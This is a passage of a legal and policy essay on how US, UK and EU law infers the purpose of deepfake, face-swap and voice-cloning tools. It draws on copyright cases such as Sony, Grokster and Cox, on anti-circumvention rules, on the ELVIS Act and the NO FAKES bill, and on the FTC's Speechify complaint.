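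### Hidden misuse and missing comparisons

Goldstein and Sastry warned that unreported cases may differ from reported ones. Researchers can often count sexual deepfakes because they end up on websites, but a phone call to a pensioner in a cloned voice usually leaves no public trace, and the victim may never learn that the voice was cloned or which model produced it. The Oxford team notes that people also make and share image models privately, so its count is incomplete.

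The published cases are also biased toward developers that detect misuse and disclose it. VibeVoice is well documented because Microsoft announced the problem. When a smaller developer reports no misuse, people may have respected the stated purpose, or the developer may have had no way of knowing otherwise.

Even a complete count of misuse would not show how much of it a release had caused. That requires an estimate of how much misuse would have occurred without the release. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides this kind of estimate, but for events other than a model release. In the spring of 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a bill against publishing intimate images without consent, and within a week MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, shut down. The aim was to test whether these events reduced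 activity elsewhere.

They counted weekly posts on three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. For each forum, they estimated what the deepfake sections would have looked like without the events. The estimate, called a synthetic control, combined other kinds of pornographic content into a mixture that had followed the same trend as the deepfake sections before the events. Actual posts and requests for deepfakes stayed at or above the estimate on all three forums, and rose significantly. Users seem to have moved to other forums more often than they stopped.

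The method can't separate the effects of the vote and the closure because they came so close together, and on one forum the increase began before either. It still gives much better evidence than a before-and-after count, since deepfakes were becoming more common anyway.

Nobody has published a similar comparison for the release of a voice or face-swap model. VibeVoice might have allowed one, because Peng and colleagues designed it for English and Chinese and warned that other languages could produce unexpected results. If the release caused a wave of fraud, reports of cloned voices should have risen faster in those two languages than in, say, Polish. But police would first have to record which scam calls used a synthetic voice, and the effect of a single model might be too small to detect when so many other cloning tools are available.

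## How law infers purpose from design, marketing and use

Courts often have to decide what a product is for when its seller has good reason to claim a harmless purpose. They look at how the company designed the product, whom it advertised to, how it earned money and what customers did with it. US copyright law has well-developed rules for this because video recorders and file-sharing programs, like face-swap and voice-cloning models, attracted lawful and unlawful users who wanted the same function.

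### From video recorders to internet providers

Film studios sued Sony because some buyers of its Betamax video recorder used it to infringe copyright. Most owners taped television programs to watch later, which the US Supreme Court accepted as fair use. In 1984 the Court held that Sony was not liable merely for selling a machine "capable of commercially significant noninfringing uses", even if it knew that some buyers would break the law. Under this rule, a court may not presume a bad purpose solely from the design or sale of such a product.

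*Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios v. Grokster* (2005) concerned two companies, Grokster and StreamCast, whose programs let people copy files from one another's computers. On one of the networks, 90% of the available works were copyrighted. The companies argued that people could also share public domain works and music whose owners welcomed copying, which a lower court had treated as a nearly complete defense. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that a company that distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for its users' infringement if clear statements or other active steps show that purpose.

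In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the Court emphasized three kinds of evidence. The companies had courted former users of Napster, a file-sharing service then facing lawsuits over mass infringement. Neither company had tried to develop filters. Both sold advertising, so they earned more as use of the software grew, and most of that use was infringing. The Court added that the advertising revenue would not have proved an unlawful purpose by itself, and it said the same of the missing filters in a footnote.

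Some of the most revealing evidence came from StreamCast's internal documents, which referred constantly to Napster. The Court treated the company's planned advertisements as proof of its purpose, whether or not it had ever sent them. A company's own words can therefore be strong evidence against it, but they are much weaker evidence in its favor. Justice Ginsburg complained in a concurring opinion that the lower courts had found lawful uses largely on the basis of declarations that the companies submitted, some of them hearsay. On her approach, a developer who says that its voice model is popular with dubbing studios would have to provide evidence that studios actually use it.

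In March 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed companies' liability for their users' copyright infringement. Cox Communications, an internet provider, had kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally, and a jury had awarded the copyright owners $1 billion. The Court reversed the verdict. As the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains, copyright owners must now show that a company either induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* describes a tailored service as one "primarily designed for infringement". Two justices agreed with the result but thought the Court had needlessly ruled out other theories of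 liability, such as aiding and abetting. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to also protect AI companies whose users infringe.

Under this standard, knowing about misuse is not enough to make a company liable, which helps companies that disclose it. When Microsoft announced that people were misusing VibeVoice, it also admitted that it knew. If knowledge were enough, a company might prefer not to look for misuse. The drawback is that a company can keep serving a customer after many warnings, as Cox did.

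### A three-part test for tools

Copyright does not protect a face or the sound of a voice, so these rulings are only a model for laws on synthetic media. Legislators have borrowed more directly from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans trafficking in tools that break digital locks, such as the encryption on a DVD. Under the text in Duke Law School's *Anti-Circumvention*, the ban covers a tool if any one of these is true:

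1. its makers primarily designed or produced it to get around the lock;
2. it has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from that;
3. the seller markets it for getting around the lock, or knows that a partner does.

A tool needs to meet only one part of the test, so a tool with little use beyond the prohibited one still meets it, however carefully it is advertised. The seller's explanation of its motives isn't part of the test, though its advertisements can prove the third part.

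*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows that a good reason for creating a tool may do little to protect someone who distributes it. Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online created DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. The evidence suggested that Johansen wanted to play DVDs on Linux, an operating system that had no licensed player. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted the program on his website with an article about it. Whatever Johansen's motive, the program's function was to decrypt DVDs, and a federal appeals court upheld an order that barred Corley from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it.

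The outcome therefore depends heavily on which purpose a court considers. A tool has an immediate purpose, such as removing encryption, and its maker may have a further one, such as watching a film on Linux. The word "seeks" in the 2026 biology policy also refers to the immediate purpose. A face-swap app's immediate purpose is to put one person's face on another person's body. That is not wrong in itself, so legislators have to specify what makes the tool objectionable. US legislators have mostly chosen the lack of permission from the person copied, rather than deception.

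### Tools that copy a particular person

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, makes people liable for distributing certain tools as well as fakes. The enacted text, in LegiScan's *Tennessee 2023 HB2091 Chaptered*, covers software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce "a particular, identifiable individual's" photograph, voice or likeness, if the distributor knows that the individual did not authorize making that likeness available. The word "function" lets a tool fit this description whatever its maker intended. Someone who trains a model of one singer as a private joke and then posts it has distributed a tool with that function. Right of Publicity Roadmap calls the Act a significant expansion of Tennessee law, because liability no longer depends on a commercial context and only the First Amendment seems to limit it.

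It is less clear whether the clause covers a general voice-cloning service. On a narrow reading, it covers only tools dedicated to one person, like the celebrity add-ons that Civitai used to host. On a broad reading, it covers every cloning service, because each clone is of a particular person. I think the narrow reading fits the words better, but a court has to settle it.

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as reported by the Judiciary Committee in June 2026, would create a federal right to control realistic digital copies of one's voice and appearance. It adapts the three-part test from 1998. A product is covered if its makers primarily designed it to produce unauthorized replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals", if it has only limited commercial purpose or use apart from that, or if the seller markets it for that purpose. A distributor is liable only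 if it also knows what the product is or deliberately avoids finding out. Another clause protects anyone who supplies a tool that is merely capable of producing replicas.

The bill gives declared intent a modest role in licensing. A license to copy a living person's voice or face would be valid only if it were in writing, signed, and included a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. It could last no more than ten years, or five for a minor, whose license would also need a court's approval. (Union agreements could set other terms.)

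Exceptions for news, satire and parody depend on how someone uses the replica. The exception for documentaries depends on the effect on the audience, and it does not apply if the replica creates a false impression that the work is an authentic recording in which the person took part. None of these exceptions covers sexually explicit replicas.

The Judiciary Committee advanced the bill on June 18, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes Passes*, from Senator Blackburn's office, says the latest version adds an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions and would preempt future state laws on digital replicas. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly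 blocked the bill on the Senate floor on September 30.

### The trade regulator and the Speechify complaint

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has wavered over how to treat firms that supply the means of impersonation. Since April 2024 an FTC rule has banned impersonating businesses and government agencies. When the FTC adopted the rule, it also proposed extending it to protect individuals and to cover firms that know, or have reason to know, that customers will use their products to impersonate someone. "Reason to know" is a much lower standard than the purpose that the Supreme Court required in *Grokster*.

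In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of supplying the means of deception with a feature that wrote detailed customer reviews from very little input, and ordered the company not to offer it. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set that order aside and objected to condemning a service merely because people could misuse it.

In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify. Neither of the two legal theories in its complaint requires proof that Speechify wanted anyone to commit fraud.

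Under the first theory, unfairness, a practice is unlawful if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The Consumer Federation of America argues that someone whose voice is cloned by a stranger is usually not a Speechify customer and cannot prevent the cloning. It also argues that better identity and consent checks would cost the company little.

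The second theory, deception, rests on the company's own statements. Speechify's terms forbade misleading clones made without the speaker's explicit consent. Yet according to the complaint, the company said on its website that the technology could "clone anyone's voice in seconds", and its blog promoted a "Barack Obama voice simulator" for uses such as pranks. The Federation found no sign that Obama had licensed his voice. It also alleges that a script-reading step looked like a consent check but verified nothing, which could mislead customers about the product's safety.

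The advertising that contradicts the official policy and the lack of a working filter resemble the evidence in *Grokster*. The Federation adds that Speechify knew about the weakness from the Consumer Reports test and had not answered the organization's questions. Speechify's later consent rule for developers does not deal with the advertising.

The complaint's evidence of injury is weaker. It cites $3.5 billion in reported losses to imposter scams in 2025, but that figure covers all imposter scams, many of which need no cloned voice. The Federation's tests show what Speechify's products could do but don't measure how much fraud customers committed with them. Speechify might also invoke Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for other people's content. The Federation replies that Speechify generates the audio itself.

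The complaint also cites the ELVIS Act and digital forgery laws in Pennsylvania and Washington State. The two forgery laws, both from 2025, mainly target a person who passes off a fake likeness as genuine to defraud or harm someone. Prosecutors can infer that intent from the clip, the message that came with it and the money the sender asked for. It is harder to apply such a law to the company that made the tool, because the company may never have seen the message.

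### Action against nudification tools

British legislators have focused on the purpose for which a tool was built or altered. The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, made it an offence to possess or supply a generator of child sexual abuse images, meaning anything "made or adapted" for creating them. In December 2025 the government said it would also outlaw tools for nudifying adults. In March 2026 the European Parliament instead backed an EU ban on nudification systems that exempts those with effective safeguards against producing such images. A developer could qualify for that exemption by showing that its safeguards work, without having to prove the system's purpose.

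Enforcement has often relied on other laws. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months. One site made its purpose clear by suggesting that men use it to get a woman's nudes instead of wasting time on dates. Italy's data protection authority acted against the nudification app Clothoff in October 2025 over its handling of personal data. The next month, Ofcom fined the operator of another nudification site £50,000 for failing to check users' ages, a duty that also applies to sites hosting ordinary pornography.

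These cases suggest that a regulator can sometimes act faster by enforcing a rule that doesn't depend on purpose, such as an age-check requirement. But an age check doesn't protect the woman in the photograph, so such a rule may solve a different problem.

### The EU AI Act's two bases

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems partly by purpose and partly by capability. A system can be high-risk because its intended purpose appears on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. The Act defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", as described in the provider's instructions, promotional materials and technical documents.

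This comes closer to declared intent than any of the American tests, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier criticized the draft for that reason. The definition still limits evasion a little, because a provider's advertisements count along with its paperwork. And someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

The EU AI Act classifies general-purpose models by capability. A model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer's plans for the model don't affect this classification. A typical voice-cloning model does one kind of task and needs far less computation, and the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include making film effects or audiobooks. Most face-swap and voice-cloning models therefore meet neither the Act's capability test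 nor its intended-use test.

The remaining rules mostly concern transparency. Providers must make synthetic output detectable by machine, and people or organizations that use a system professionally to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake by how it would appear to a viewer, regardless of why someone made it. If a work is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, the disclosure can be discreet enough not to spoil it, but the maker's private intention is not enough to qualify. A fraudster will ignore the disclosure rule, but machine-readable marks may remain in the output if the fraudster uses a compliant service.

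| Rule or proposal | What it mainly turns on |
|---|---|
| ELVIS Act, tool clause | Inferred purpose or function, plus knowledge |
| NO FAKES bill, tool clause | Inferred purpose, plus knowledge |
| FTC unfairness | Outcome: injury and whether people can avoid it |
| Pennsylvania and Washington forgery laws | The user's intent, inferred from conduct |
| UK bill on abuse-image generators | Inferred purpose: "made or adapted" |
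| European Parliament's nudification ban | Capability, including safeguards |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Declared intent, including advertisements |
| AI Act, systemic-risk models | Capability |
| AI Act, deepfake disclosure | Outcome: how the content appears to viewers |

### One app, three marketing stories

Suppose three sellers offer the same face-swap app, which needs one photograph and a short video. The first advertises it to film studios, the second for pranks on friends and colleagues, and the third for putting any woman's face into pornography. A court applies the three-part test from 1998, replacing breaking a digital lock with making realistic images of people who have not agreed. It also obtains a sample of 1,000 videos from each seller's customers. The numbers are invented.

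| Part of the test | Film effects | Pranks | Sexual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary design | Not met | Probably not met | Unclear from the code alone |
| Videos in which everyone had agreed | 950 | 300 | 40 |
| Limited other purpose or use | Not met | Disputed | Met |
| Marketing | Not met | Met, if the ads show unsuspecting targets | Met |

The three sellers' code is identical, so a court can't use it to tell them apart. Design would count for more if the third seller had added a library of explicit scenes or removed a nudity filter. The second part is ambiguous, because a court might consider either the seller's own service or the underlying app. If it considers the app, the film studios' work could protect all three sellers on this point. The case then depends on the third part, and anyone can save the evidence for that from a website.

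A seller that markets a face-swap model for film can also attract customers who use it to make nonconsensual pornography. If 600 of 1,000 videos made with the model were nonconsensual pornography, the other 400 might still count as a commercially significant use, and the seller could pass a test based on such use. In *Grokster*, the film and music companies wanted a rule against products that people used "principally" to infringe copyright, but the Court declined to set a threshold.

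Suppose the test targets deception instead of missing consent. The prank seller still fails if it promises that its app will fool colleagues, even if the people whose faces appear have agreed. The pornography seller may pass by labeling every video as fantasy. Under the NO FAKES bill's wording, all three sellers might pass, because the app works on anybody and none of them has aimed it at a "specifically identified" person. A customer who published an unauthorized video could be liable, but the clause covering tools that are merely capable of producing such videos would probably protect the seller.

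### Liability for what a model can do

In *Combatting deepfakes*, written for the campaign group Control AI, Miotti and Wasil (2024) warned that under a British bill of the time, the maker of a tool for intimate deepfakes could escape liability by claiming that the tool was meant only for consensual images. To avoid such arguments about purpose, they proposed making developers liable for negligence unless the developers took reasonable steps to stop their models from producing deepfakes and showed that users could not easily get around those steps. Companies that provide models or computing power would have to monitor users and cut off malicious ones.

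Miotti and Wasil compare this with satellite-navigation chips, which manufacturers must design to stop working above certain speeds to prevent their use in weapons. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a chip can measure its speed, but a face-swap model can't detect whether the person in a photograph has consented. A hosted service could add a consent check, but a developer who publishes the model's parameters could hardly show that users can't remove the safeguards. The proposal might therefore amount to a ban on open-weight release of capable models.

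It would also burden honest developers whose models other people misuse, the result the Supreme Court tried to avoid in *Sony*. The proposal's definition of deepfakes covers only nonconsensual fakes that a reasonable person would mistake for real, so a sexual image clearly labeled as fake could fall outside it. Still, negligence has an advantage over inferred purpose, because a developer can be liable for ignoring a foreseeable danger even if it never advertised the harmful use.

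### General tools, reworded advertisements and late action

Tests that infer purpose work best against products with a narrow market. General image editors, voice models and chatbots have so many lawful uses that their makers can usually pass these tests, even if the total amount of abuse is large. In January 2026, after people used X's chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs, Ofcom opened an investigation into X under the UK's Online Safety Act. That law concerns how a platform handles illegal content and the risk of it, so Ofcom did not have to show that anyone had designed Grok to undress people.

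Sellers can also disguise a product's purpose by changing how they advertise it. When Meta sued the company behind the nudification app CrushAI in 2025, Meta said such advertisers used harmless-looking pictures and new web addresses to get past its reviewers. These changes help sellers less in court, where a plaintiff can demand internal messages, sales records and old advertisements. A hobbyist who wrote "for research" on a model's download page may have no such records.

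Courts are also slow. The copyright owners sued Cox in 2018, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2026. When a developer decides whether to release a model, a reviewer can examine only the design, the safeguards and the marketing plan.

For downloadable software, even a quick court order may come too late. Johansen posted DeCSS in the autumn of 1999. Copies were widely available online within months, but the order against Corley removed the program from only one website.
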